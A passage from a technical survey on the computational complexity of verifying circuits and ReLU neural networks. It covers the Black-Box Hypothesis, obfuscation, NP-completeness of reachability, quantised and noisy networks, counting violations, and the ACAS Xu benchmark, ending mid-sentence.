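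UP-hardness has a short proof. For any non-trivial counting property, there is a number $a$ such that exactly one of the counts $a$ and $a + 1$ has the property. Given a problem in UP, one can write its checker as a circuit $C$ that takes a possible certificate as input. $C$ outputs 1 on exactly one input if the answer is yes and on none if it is no. A second circuit $D$ has an extra input bit. When this bit is 0, $D$ outputs 1 on exactly $a$ inputs, and when it is 1, $D$ does what $C$ does. $D$ therefore outputs 1 on $a$ inputs if the answer is no and on $a + 1$ if it is yes, so deciding whether $D$ has the property answers the original question.

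This argument does not give NP-hardness, because a problem in NP can have many certificates for a yes-answer. If the property is "an odd number of inputs", two certificates have the same effect as none. Hemaspaandra and Rothe list the properties that avoid this difficulty in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*. If only finitely many counts have the property, let $a$ be the largest of them. One or more certificates then raise the count above $a$, where the property fails, so deciding the property is coNP-hard. If only finitely many counts lack the property, deciding it is NP-hard for the same reason.

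For the remaining properties, Hemaspaandra and Rothe raised the lower bound from one certificate to any constant number. Thakur and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Lower bounds and the hardness of counting properties*, raised it again to a polynomial number, which gives the class FewP. A small change to the proof above shows why. For each $j$ from 1 up to the largest possible number of certificates, we build a circuit that takes $j$ different certificates in increasing order and outputs 1 if all of them are valid. We then add $a$ to its count as before. If there are no certificates, every circuit has count $a$. If there are $h$ certificates, there is only one way to list all $h$ in increasing order, so the circuit for $j = h$ has count $a + 1$, which gives a different answer.

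Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in the 1980s how to use randomness to reduce many certificates to one. Their method adds conditions, each requiring an even number of ones among some randomly chosen input bits. Each condition removes about half of the certificates, so with the right number of conditions there is a reasonable chance that exactly one survives. *Unique-SAT, Toda's Theorem, Circuit Lower Bounds* (Beame, 2016) shows that this chance is at least $1/(8n)$ for a satisfiable formula with $n$ variables, and repeating the method can increase the chance of success. A fast algorithm for any non-trivial counting property would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for SAT.

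### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Another way to leave out the easy properties is to change what counts as trivial. To compare the outputs on all zeros and all ones, one does not have to look at the gates, since two queries to a black box are enough. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, conjectured that this is the only way for a semantic property to be easy. They called the conjecture the scaled-down Rice's theorem, and later authors call it the Black-Box Hypothesis:

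*If a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can decide a semantic property from the circuit, then a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can decide it from queries alone.*

In both cases, the algorithm must be right with probability at least 2/3 on every circuit. The black-box algorithm also receives the number of input bits and an upper limit on the circuit's size, and its running time may be polynomial in both.

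The hypothesis implies that P differs from NP. A black box that has answered 0 to every query so far may be a circuit that always outputs 0, or one that outputs 1 on a single untried input. Both circuits can be small, so the size limit does not help to distinguish them. Even a randomised algorithm needs on the order of $2^n$ queries to do so reliably. If P equalled NP, however, a polynomial-time algorithm could distinguish them by reading the circuit. Satisfiability would then be easy to decide from the circuit but hard to decide from queries, so the hypothesis would be false. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) explains that P versus NP is, in this sense, a question about how much it helps to replace a black box with a circuit.

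| Does the circuit... | Given the circuit | Given only queries |
|---|---|---|
| output 1 on a given input? | In P | 1 query |
| give the same output on all zeros and all ones? | In P | 2 queries |
| output 1 on some input? | NP-complete | About $2^n$ queries |
| output 0 on every input? | coNP-complete | About $2^n$ queries |
| output 1 on an odd number of inputs? | UP-hard, and NP-hard under randomised reductions | About $2^n$ queries |

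The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP because it covers all semantic properties, including ones that nobody has proved NP-hard.

### Functions that no circuit can hide

If a perfect obfuscator existed, the hypothesis would be true. An obfuscator rewrites a circuit to make it hard to understand without changing the function it computes. It would be perfect if anything that could be computed efficiently from the rewritten circuit could also be computed efficiently from queries. An efficient algorithm that decides a semantic property must also give the right answer on the rewritten circuit, so that answer could be computed efficiently from queries alone.

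Barak and colleagues proved that no perfect obfuscator exists. They constructed functions with a secret that anyone can extract from any circuit for the function, but that nobody can efficiently find by querying. In simplified form, the construction works like this:

1. The function contains a random password $\alpha$, a random reply $\beta$ and a secret bit. On input $\alpha$, it outputs $\beta$ and the secret bit. Someone who makes queries has almost no chance of guessing $\alpha$.
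2. Other inputs give access to encrypted data. One returns $\alpha$ with every bit encrypted. Another kind takes two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, and returns the gate's output in encrypted form. A third kind returns $\alpha$ unencrypted, but only in exchange for an encryption of $\beta$.
3. Someone who has a circuit for the function can run it on the encrypted password, one gate at a time, using the second kind of input for each gate. The result includes an encryption of $\beta$, which they can exchange for $\alpha$ and then use to get the secret bit.
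4. Someone who can only make queries has no list of gates to work through, so they never obtain an encryption of $\beta$. If the encryption is secure, the encrypted password tells them nothing.

Rewriting the circuit does not prevent this attack, because step 3 works with any circuit that computes the function. Secure encryption of this kind exists if there are one-way functions that are hard to invert even on typical inputs. The proof that efficient perfect obfuscators are impossible does not need to assume that such functions exist, because an efficient obfuscator could be used to build one.

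The same construction refutes a broader version of the hypothesis, for promise problems. In a promise problem, the algorithm has to be right only on inputs of a certain kind, and may answer anything on the rest. Here the promise is that a circuit computes one of the functions above, and the problem is to decide whether its secret bit is 1. This is easy to do by reading the circuit but, if one-way functions exist, infeasible by querying it. The example does not refute the original hypothesis, which allows no promise. To turn it into a property of all circuits, an algorithm would also have to recognise the circuits that do not compute one of these functions, and such a circuit may differ from one of them in only one of its $2^n$ outputs.

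Barak and colleagues show that, if factoring is hard, even circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can contain such secrets. A threshold gate outputs 1 when the sum of its inputs, a whole number $z$, is at least some number $t$. Two ReLU units can do the same, since ReLU$(z - t + 1)$ − ReLU$(z - t)$ is 1 if $z \geq t$ and 0 otherwise. So, under the same assumption, some ReLU networks of fixed depth have secrets that anyone with the weights can find, however someone rewrites those weights.

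Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The impossibility proof does not rule out this goal, because the obfuscated circuit may reveal information that cannot be learned from queries.

### What would follow if the hypothesis failed

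If Circuit-SAT has an efficient algorithm, the Black-Box Hypothesis is false. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) conjecture the converse, that any failure of the hypothesis would give a reasonably efficient algorithm for Circuit-SAT, and prove it for failures of a particular kind.

Their proof uses the idea of sensitivity. Take a function $f$ and change its output on one input. If this changes whether $f$ has the property, the property is sensitive to $f$ at that input. "Outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs" is sensitive to every function at all $2^n$ inputs. Now suppose that an efficient algorithm $A$ can decide some property from a circuit, and that the property is sensitive at $s$ inputs to a function $f$ with a small circuit $C_f$. One can then test whether any other circuit $C$ is satisfiable:

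1. Use Valiant and Vazirani's method to turn $C$ into a list of circuits $C_1, \ldots, C_n$. If $C$ never outputs 1, neither does any circuit on the list. If $C$ is satisfiable, then with probability at least 1/2 some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input.
2. Choose a random string $r$ of $n$ bits and replace each $C_i(x)$ with $C_i(x \oplus r)$, where ⊕ is XOR applied bit by bit. This moves the single satisfying input, if there is one, to a random position.
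3. Combine each shifted circuit with $C_f$ by taking the XOR of their outputs. If $C$ is unsatisfiable, the combination still computes $f$. If step 1 has isolated one satisfying input, one of the combinations computes $f$ with a single output flipped.
4. Run $A$ on $C_f$ and on each combination. If any answer differs from the answer for $C_f$, then $C$ is satisfiable.

If $A$ makes no errors, the answers never differ when $C$ is unsatisfiable. A standard technique can remove $A$'s errors. When $C$ is satisfiable, the test detects this with probability at least $\frac{1}{2} \cdot s/2^n$, which is the chance that the isolation works and the flipped output is in a sensitive position.

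For counting properties, this probability is high. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that every non-trivial counting property is sensitive to some function $f$ with a small circuit on at least half of its inputs. The test then succeeds at least a quarter of the time, and a few repetitions make it reliable. Their version also covers properties whose cutoff depends on $n$, such as "outputs 1 on more than half of all inputs". Because the right $f$ may be hard to find, the result gives a series of polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length, with $f$ built in, rather than a single algorithm.

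If $s$ is much smaller than $2^n$ but still exponential, the test rarely succeeds. A method for amplifying small success probabilities then gives circuits of size $2^{o(n)}$ that solve Circuit-SAT for circuits with $n$ inputs and up to $2^{o(n)}$ gates, where $o(n)$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

Another argument in the paper is closer to Rice's original proof. Suppose an algorithm could quickly decide whether a given circuit's function can be computed by a circuit below some size limit. To test whether $C$ is satisfiable, we can choose a random function $h$ on a few extra input bits and build $C(x)$ AND $h(y)$. If $C$ is unsatisfiable, the result is always 0 and needs almost no gates. If $C$ is satisfiable, fixing $x$ to a satisfying input leaves $h$, which almost certainly needs a large circuit because it is random. Deciding whether a circuit can be shrunk below a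 given size is therefore at least as hard as Circuit-SAT, under randomised reductions.

In 2017 these results looked like strong evidence that the hypothesis would be hard to disprove, because a series of small circuits for satisfiability would have contradicted a version of the exponential time hypothesis. The exponential time hypothesis has since failed in its standard form, so the evidence is now weaker. The conclusion about Circuit-SAT would still be new, because the 3SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not help with circuits that have many more gates than inputs. Translating a circuit into a 3SAT formula adds a variable for each gate.

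In 2019, Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, which implies that any property that takes exponentially many queries to decide is highly sensitive at some function. This does not complete the argument of Impagliazzo and colleagues, because that function may have no small circuit.

### Weaker readers and simpler circuits

Whether reading a circuit helps depends on the kind of circuit and on the algorithm reading it. Impagliazzo and colleagues give examples where it helps and where it doesn't. A read-once branching program is a flowchart that tests each input bit at most once on any path. An algorithm that reads the program can decide whether it ever outputs 1 by looking for a path from the start to a box marked 1, but an algorithm that can only query it may need exponential time. The hypothesis is therefore false for these flowcharts. It is true for formulas that use only AND and OR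 and contain each variable once, because about $n^2$ queries are enough to reconstruct the formula.

*Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) proves the hypothesis for models of computation much weaker than polynomial-time algorithms. One example is AC0, the class of polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers, in which AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. Researchers proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

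Suppose that an AC0 reader could decide a non-trivial semantic property of circuits with a given number of inputs. Assume that the constant 0 function lacks the property and that some circuit $C$ has it. For any string $y$, let $D_y$ be the circuit that outputs $C(x)$ AND parity$(y)$, with $y$ written into it as constants. If $y$ has an odd number of ones, $D_y$ computes the same function as $C$. Otherwise it always outputs 0. The reader's answer for $D_y$ therefore gives the parity of $y$. Writing the description of $D_y$ requires only copying the bits of $y$ into a fixed text, so AC0 could compute parity, which is a contradiction. For example, an AC0 reader cannot decide what a circuit outputs when all its inputs are 0.

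Chapman and Williams also point out that, by the work of Impagliazzo and colleagues, if the algorithms that read a circuit's description are themselves polynomial-size circuits, the hypothesis for counting properties is true exactly when no such circuits solve Circuit-SAT. Chapman and Williams describe the original hypothesis as a major open problem. It is still unproved, and a proof would also settle P versus NP.

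Some researchers use a related conjecture as a working assumption. *The Quantum Strong Exponential-Time Hypothesis* (2019) conjectures that, for certain properties, a quantum computer that reads the circuit needs at least as many time steps as the number of quantum queries the property requires. *Fine-Grained Complexity via Quantum Natural Proofs* (2025) builds on this conjecture and notes its similarity to the Black-Box Hypothesis.

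### Reading a network's weights

Since ReLU networks can imitate circuits, the hypothesis would apply to networks with 0/1 inputs. If the hypothesis is true and a semantic property takes exponentially many queries to decide, no efficient algorithm can reliably decide from the weights whether an arbitrary network has that property. In this respect, an auditor with the weights would be no better off than a customer who can only send inputs and see outputs.

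Weights would still be useful if the hypothesis were true, because it concerns algorithms that have to work for every circuit, and a particular network may be much easier. In the earlier example with three ReLU units, the weights give a one-line proof that the output never falls below 0.07, which no finite number of queries could prove. The hypothesis also does not apply to questions about how a network computes its outputs, such as what a certain unit responds to, because the answers can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

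It also does not rule out approximate answers. An auditor may only need to distinguish networks that fail on more than 1% of inputs from networks that never fail, and random queries do this well. This is a promise problem, since it ignores networks that fail on a smaller but nonzero share of inputs. Knowing how someone built a network is also a kind of promise, and the example of the secret bit shows that an auditor can then learn things from the weights that they could not learn from queries.

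If the hypothesis is false, at least one semantic property is easy to determine from a circuit's description but hard to determine by querying the circuit, though that property might be artificial. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every network whether it ever produces a forbidden output. This holds whether or not the hypothesis is true.

None of these theorems shows that training produces the hard cases, but it may be possible to deliberately generate circuits that are hard to analyse. According to a result announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), if Circuit-SAT is hard in the worst case, a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation would make it hard on average too.

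## Feedforward ReLU networks

The circuits in the previous section take only zeros and ones as input. Most neural networks take real numbers, so no computer could run one on all of its infinitely many possible inputs. Algorithms can still decide precise questions about all the inputs of a feedforward ReLU network, and the most basic of these questions is NP-complete, like Circuit-SAT.

That question, called reachability, is whether any allowed input to a given network produces an output in a given region. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) describes the allowed inputs and the output region with linear inequalities, such as $0 \leq x_1 \leq 10$ or $x_1 + x_2 \leq 5$. If a network controls a car, for example, the allowed inputs could be those with an obstacle less than ten metres ahead, and the region could be the outputs that make the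 car accelerate, so the developer hopes the answer is no. Some properties require several such questions. To check that small changes to a picture never change its label, one can ask, for each wrong label, whether any small change produces it.

### Guessing which units are active

Reachability is in NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate. When Guy Katz and co-authors announced in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, they used the obvious certificate, an input that produces an output in the region. But an input is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and Sälzer and Lange point out that the 2017 proof doesn't limit how many digits a certificate needs.

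Their own certificate is a list of which ReLU units are active. A unit with weighted sum $z$ is active if $z$ is positive, and otherwise it outputs 0. With this list, a checker can replace every unit by something simpler:

- If the unit is active, its output is $z$, and the checker adds the condition $z \geq 0$.
- If the unit is inactive, its output is 0, and the checker adds the condition $z \leq 0$.

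This leaves a linear function and a set of linear inequalities. Finding real numbers that satisfy the inequalities is linear programming, which has polynomial-time algorithms. Any solution is an input that reaches the region. Conversely, any input that reaches the region makes certain units active, and the list of those units is a valid certificate.

The function $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$ from the first section is a small example. Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 4, and the question is whether the output can be 5. On these inputs, only the unit that computes $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ can switch between active and inactive, so two linear programs cover all of the infinitely many inputs. If the unit is active, the output is $x_1$, so the inequalities require both $x_1 = 5$ and $x_1 \leq 4$. If it is inactive, the output is $x_2$, and they require both $x_2 = 5$ and $x_2 \leq 4$. Neither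 linear program has a solution, so the output is never 5.

A network with $k$ ReLU units has at most $2^k$ such lists. Reachability therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded by a constant, however many other units there are. The difficulty comes mainly from choosing the right list rather than from the infinite number of inputs.

The original certificate also works. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) cites a standard theorem that any linear program with a solution has one whose numbers are of polynomial length. So if a network can reach the region, it does so on some input of polynomial length.

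### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The proof that reachability is NP-hard turns a 3SAT formula into a network. This is awkward because the network's inputs are real numbers, such as 0.3, while the formula's variables can only be true or false. Katz and co-authors added a component meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that it also accepts everything in between, and replaced it with one that outputs 0 only when its input is exactly 0 or 1.

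A network in Wurm (2026), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, needs no such component, because a fractional input never does better than the zeros and ones it rounds to. The network has one input $z_a$ for each variable $a$, and works in three stages:

1. For each variable, it computes one value for $a$ and one for NOT $a$:

$$\alpha_a = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_a - \tfrac{1}{2}) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_a - 1)$$

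$$\alpha_{\neg a} = 2\,\text{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - z_a) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(-z_a)$$

2. For each clause, it adds up the values of the clause's members to get a sum $s$, and then limits this to at most 1 by computing ReLU$(s)$ − ReLU$(s - 1)$.
3. It adds up the results for all clauses.

The value $\alpha_a$ is 0 until $z_a$ reaches 1/2, rises to 1 as $z_a$ goes from 1/2 to 1, and then stays at 1. The value $\alpha_{\neg a}$ falls from 1 to 0 as $z_a$ goes from 0 to 1/2 and is constant elsewhere. On inputs of zeros and ones, the output is therefore the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network has $4n$ units in the first stage, $2m$ in the second and one for the output.

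The formula (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR b) AND (a OR NOT b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b) has a network with 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 units beyond the two inputs. The formula has no satisfying assignment, because each of the four possible assignments makes exactly one clause false.

| Input $(z_a, z_b)$ | a OR b | NOT a OR b | a OR NOT b | NOT a OR NOT b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
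| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.75, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is at most 3 on every real input. Any input can be rounded to a truth assignment by replacing each value above 1/2 with 1 and every other value with 0. If this assignment makes a clause false, every member of that clause is also 0 on the original input, so the clause adds nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1, so the output is at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies. It can be much lower, as at (0.5, 0.5), where $a$ and NOT $a$ are both 0.

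If we drop the last clause, the input (1, 1) satisfies the remaining three, so the network reaches its maximum output of 3.

In general, the output can reach $m$ if the formula is satisfiable, and is at most $m - 1$ everywhere if it is not. Anyone who can decide whether the output reaches $m$ can therefore solve 3SAT, so reachability is NP-hard. (The example has only two members per clause to keep it short. Formulas of that kind are easy to solve, and the hardness comes from clauses with three.)

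### Proving that a network is safe

A network is safe if no allowed input produces an output in the bad region. Safety is the complement of reachability, so it is coNP-complete. Some safe networks therefore have no short proof of safety unless NP equals coNP.

Wurm makes the connection with unsatisfiable formulas explicit by adding one more unit, which computes

$$g = \text{ReLU}(M - (m - 1))$$

where $M$ is the output of the clause-counting network. If the formula is unsatisfiable, $M$ never exceeds $m - 1$, so $g$ is 0 on every input. If it is satisfiable, $g$ reaches 1. For the four clauses above, $g$ is an 18-unit network that always outputs 0, and a proof of this is also a proof that the formula has no satisfying assignment. With hundreds of variables, the shortest such proof may be far too long to write down.

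The same network shows why approximating the maximum can be as hard as computing it exactly. The maximum of $g$ is either 0 or 1, so an algorithm that estimated it even to within a factor of a million would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

### How simple a hard network can be

The clause-counting network has two hidden layers, but Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. With all inputs between 0 and 1, their network computes

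$$y = \sum_i \left|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \sum_j \text{ReLU}(1 - t_j)$$

Here $t_j$ is the sum of the members of clause $j$, counting $x$ for a variable and $1 - x$ for a negated one. Two ReLU units compute each absolute value. The first sum reaches $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and on such inputs the second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause. So $y$ can equal $n/2$ only if some assignment satisfies every clause. For the four clauses above, the network has eight hidden units, its target is 1, and its output never exceeds 0.

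The problem is still NP-hard if every weight and constant is $-c$, 0 or $d$, for any positive rational numbers $c$ and $d$. It is also NP-hard if each ReLU unit has only one input with a nonzero weight. Almost any trained network would violate these restrictions, though a particular one may still be easy to verify.

Having few inputs helps more. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each, so an algorithm can list the regions and solve a linear program for each one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a running time of about $n^{hd}$, times a polynomial, for a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units. This is polynomial if $h$ and $d$ are constants, but with five inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units, $n^{hd}$ is already $10^{30}$.

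Limiting only the depth or only the number of inputs $d$ is not enough to make verification efficient. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard for networks with a single input and any number of layers. For networks with one hidden layer, they convert a version of the Facebook problem from the first section, finding $k$ people who are all friends with each other, into a question about a network with only $k$ inputs. A verification method whose running time did not have $d$ in the exponent of $n$ would therefore give a similarly fast method for finding $k$ mutual friends, and most researchers believe that none exists.

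Froese and colleagues also conclude that the exponent must grow in proportion to $d$, which would make listing the regions close to the best possible method. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption at the time. The 3SAT algorithms of October 2026, described in the first section, have since refuted that hypothesis. The claim about mutual friends is weaker and may still be true.

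### Counting quantifiers

Many properties compare two runs of a network, or two different networks. Wurm gives a general method for finding an upper limit on how hard these properties are to verify. It uses a theorem from Eduardo Sontag's *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985).

Sontag's theorem is about statements that begin with quantifiers over real numbers, followed by linear equations and inequalities joined by AND, OR and NOT. For example, "for all $x$ there exists $y$ such that $y > x$ and $y < x + 1$" has two blocks of quantifiers, one "for all" and one "there exists". Deciding whether statements with $k$ blocks are true is complete for level $k$ of the polynomial hierarchy. With one block, the problem is NP-complete if the statement begins with "there exists" and coNP-complete if it begins with "for all".

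A ReLU unit fits into this language. If its weighted sum is $z$ and its output is $y$, then

$$(y = z \text{ AND } z \geq 0) \text{ OR } (y = 0 \text{ AND } z \leq 0)$$

The weights are fixed, so $z$ is a linear expression in the outputs of earlier units. One such condition per unit describes the whole network, in a formula only a constant factor longer than the network's description. The units' outputs are extra variables, but the input determines them, so they can be quantified in the same block as the input. A property with $k$ alternating blocks of quantifiers over inputs therefore lies no higher than level $k$.

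Showing that a property really is that hard takes a separate reduction. For three common properties with a single "for all" block, the network $g$ supplies one:

| Property | Statement | Why it is coNP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: two networks compute the same function | For all $x$, $N_1(x) = N_2(x)$ | $g$ is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable |
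| Non-interference: secret inputs do not affect the output | For all $x$ and $x'$ with the same public inputs, $N(x) = N(x')$ | If every input is secret, $g$ has the property exactly when it is constant |
| Monotonicity: raising a certain input never lowers the output | For all $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in that input, with $x'$ higher, $N(x) \leq N(x')$ | ReLU$(g - t)$ falls as $t$ rises from 0 to 1, unless $g$ is always 0 |

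All three properties are therefore coNP-complete. A bank might need monotonicity if its risk score must not fall when an applicant's debts rise. Non-interference could show that a model's output reveals nothing about a patient's name. An equivalence tool can check non-interference by testing whether the outputs of two copies of the network always agree when the copies share public inputs but have separate secret inputs.

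Wurm cautions that exact non-interference is the wrong requirement for most trained networks, because they will usually fail it by a margin too small to matter. One can instead require the two outputs to differ by at most $\delta$. This adds no quantifier, so the relaxed property is also in coNP.

The rule places backdoors up to one level higher because the question is whether some trigger works for all inputs. The rule does not cover uncertain weights, because a weight multiplies another variable.

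### Finite precision

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results. Many devices run quantised networks, which save time and memory by storing numbers with low precision, often 4 to 8 bits. A proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the one that runs. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes earlier work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that fooled the floating-point version of a network that was provably robust in exact arithmetic.

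Alsmann and colleagues prove that reachability with linear inequalities remains NP-complete under finite precision. Each input then has only finitely many values, but 300 inputs of 8 bits each still have $2^{2400}$ possible combinations. Membership in NP is simpler to show than before, because an input now has a fixed number of bits and can serve directly as the certificate.

The hardness proof carries over because it uses only the weights 0, 1/2 and 1, up to sign, which almost any number format can store exactly. The largest sum is about the number of clauses, so a formula with 1,000 clauses needs about 10 bits for whole numbers. Using the gates from the previous section avoids these large sums, because each gate combines only two values at a time. If the inputs are zeros and ones, every intermediate result then stays between −1 and 2.

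Henzinger and colleagues had earlier reached what looks like a more pessimistic conclusion, that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard and therefore harder than verifying exact ones. Their proof is a reduction from the game in the first section, in which two players take turns setting variables and the first player tries to make a formula true. If the opponent sets $k$ of the variables, the reduction uses numbers with $2^k$ bits, one for each combination of the opponent's choices:

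- For each variable that the opponent sets, the network outputs a fixed string of bits that lists its value in every combination.
- For each variable that the first player sets, an input to the network encodes the player's reply in every combination.
- The specification then applies AND, OR and NOT to these strings bit by bit, which evaluates the formula for all combinations at once.

With 20 variables for the opponent, each number has 1,048,576 bits. The problem's description is still short because it gives this width in binary, which takes only 21 digits.

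Alsmann and colleagues trace the extra difficulty to two features of this setup. One is the specification, which can refer to individual bits, whereas linear inequalities cannot. The other is the short description of the width. PSPACE-hardness appears only when both are present:

| | Linear inequalities | Specifications about individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Network already stored at the chosen width | NP-complete | NP-complete |
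| Exact weights, with the width given as a binary number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers |

For floating-point numbers, the lower right entry is also PSPACE-complete if the exponent has a fixed length. Without that limit, the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP, but its exact complexity is unknown. Henzinger and colleagues had noted that their specifications are richer than the ones people usually check. For an 8-bit network with an ordinary specification, rounding can change the answer but does not put the problem in a higher complexity class.

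### Random noise on the weights

The clause-counting network depends on exact values, such as the thresholds at 1/2. Perhaps small random changes to the weights would make hard-to-verify networks easy to verify. Random changes have a similar effect on the simplex algorithm, a popular method for linear programming. It takes exponential time on some contrived problems, but in 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that it is fast on average after small random changes to any problem. Their approach, called smoothed analysis, averages the running time over random changes to each problem and then takes the worst of these averages.

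Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that exact verification can remain hard after random noise is added to a network's parameters. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and constant then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005. No sound and complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time for every choice of network, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which most researchers doubt. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs to each unit.

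An ordinary reduction from 3SAT would fail under the noise. In the clause-counting network, the difference in output between a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one can be as small as 1, however large the network is. The combined error from thousands of noisy weights could easily exceed that.

Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger result by Johan Håstad. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that are satisfiable from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. For a formula with $m$ clauses, Soltanalian builds a network whose maximum output is

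$$\frac{m - u}{3}$$

where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The maximum is $m/3$ if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise $u$ is at least $m/10$, so the maximum is at most $3m/10$. A threshold halfway between these values, at $19m/60$, has a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.0167m$, on either side.

The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to $m$, but more slowly. The bounds in the proof imply that, on any input, noise changes the output by at most about $0.009m$ on average. Random deviations from this average partly cancel in a large network, so the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$. If a fast verifier for noisy networks existed, one could therefore solve Håstad's problem by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier.

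Soltanalian tested how much depends on this growing margin, using networks made of 1 to 128 copies of a small block and measuring the noise level at which a guarantee based on the same bounds fails half the time. That level stayed close to 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the margin, but fell from 0.00115 to 0.0000085 as copies were added when only one contributed.

The theorem leaves open whether noise helps with trained networks, since its base networks are the worst an adversary can choose. It also does not rule out fast methods for special cases, such as networks with a fixed number of inputs or networks in which only a few units can switch between active and inactive. Trying every possible set of active units is already fast enough for the second case.

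### Counting violations

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how often a network fails, which a developer may want to know when comparing two networks that both fail on some inputs. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the violation rate as the share of allowed inputs on which a network breaks a given rule. They assume that each input has finitely many possible values, as it does on a computer.

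Computing this share exactly is at least as hard as reachability, because the share is above zero exactly when a violation exists, and it is probably much harder. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the violations is complete for #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that consist of counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. For example, if the inputs of the clause-counting network are restricted to zeros and ones, the number of inputs on which it outputs $m$ is the number of satisfying assignments. In the example with three clauses, (1, 1) is the only satisfying assignment, so the share is 1/4.

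Counting violations can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause has two members, as in that example, polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether a satisfying assignment exists, but counting the satisfying assignments is still #P-complete. Seinosuke Toda proved around 1990 that a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

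Marzari and colleagues count violations exactly by calling an ordinary verifier many times. The verifier checks whether a region of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains an input that is not a violation. If the region contains both, they cut it in half and repeat. Otherwise the whole region is either safe or unsafe, and they add its size to the corresponding total. For a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, they found 8,951 violations among 10,201 input pairs, or 87.7%. The number of calls grows too quickly for the method to be practical on even moderately large networks.

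Random sampling takes far less computation if an approximate share will do. About 18,500 runs on randomly chosen inputs are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of runs depends only on the accuracy and confidence required, not on the size of the network. Estimating the share to within a hundredth of a percentage point takes 10,000 times as many runs, or about 184 million.

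This accuracy is additive, meaning that the size of the error doesn't depend on the true share. It is enough to distinguish a network that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time, but not a share of zero from a share of one in $2^{300}$. An estimate that was always within a factor of two of the true share would make that distinction, because it would be zero exactly when there are no violations. It would therefore solve reachability, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such an estimate for every network unless P equals NP.

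Marzari and colleagues also have a randomised method for networks too large for an exact count. It repeatedly cuts the region of inputs in two, trying to split the violations evenly, and keeps one side at random. Once the remaining region is small enough, the method counts its violations exactly and scales the result up, with a correction that makes it a lower bound on the true share with high probability. It still needs a verifier for the exact count and a way to find violations to begin with, so it does not avoid the hardness of reachability.

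## What verification tools achieve on real networks

The hardness theorems concern the worst network of each kind, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. Researchers can only find out how much easier by trying, and many of them started with a set of small networks for preventing aircraft collisions.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft advice on how to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might have been too large for certified aircraft hardware. They then tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to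 the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

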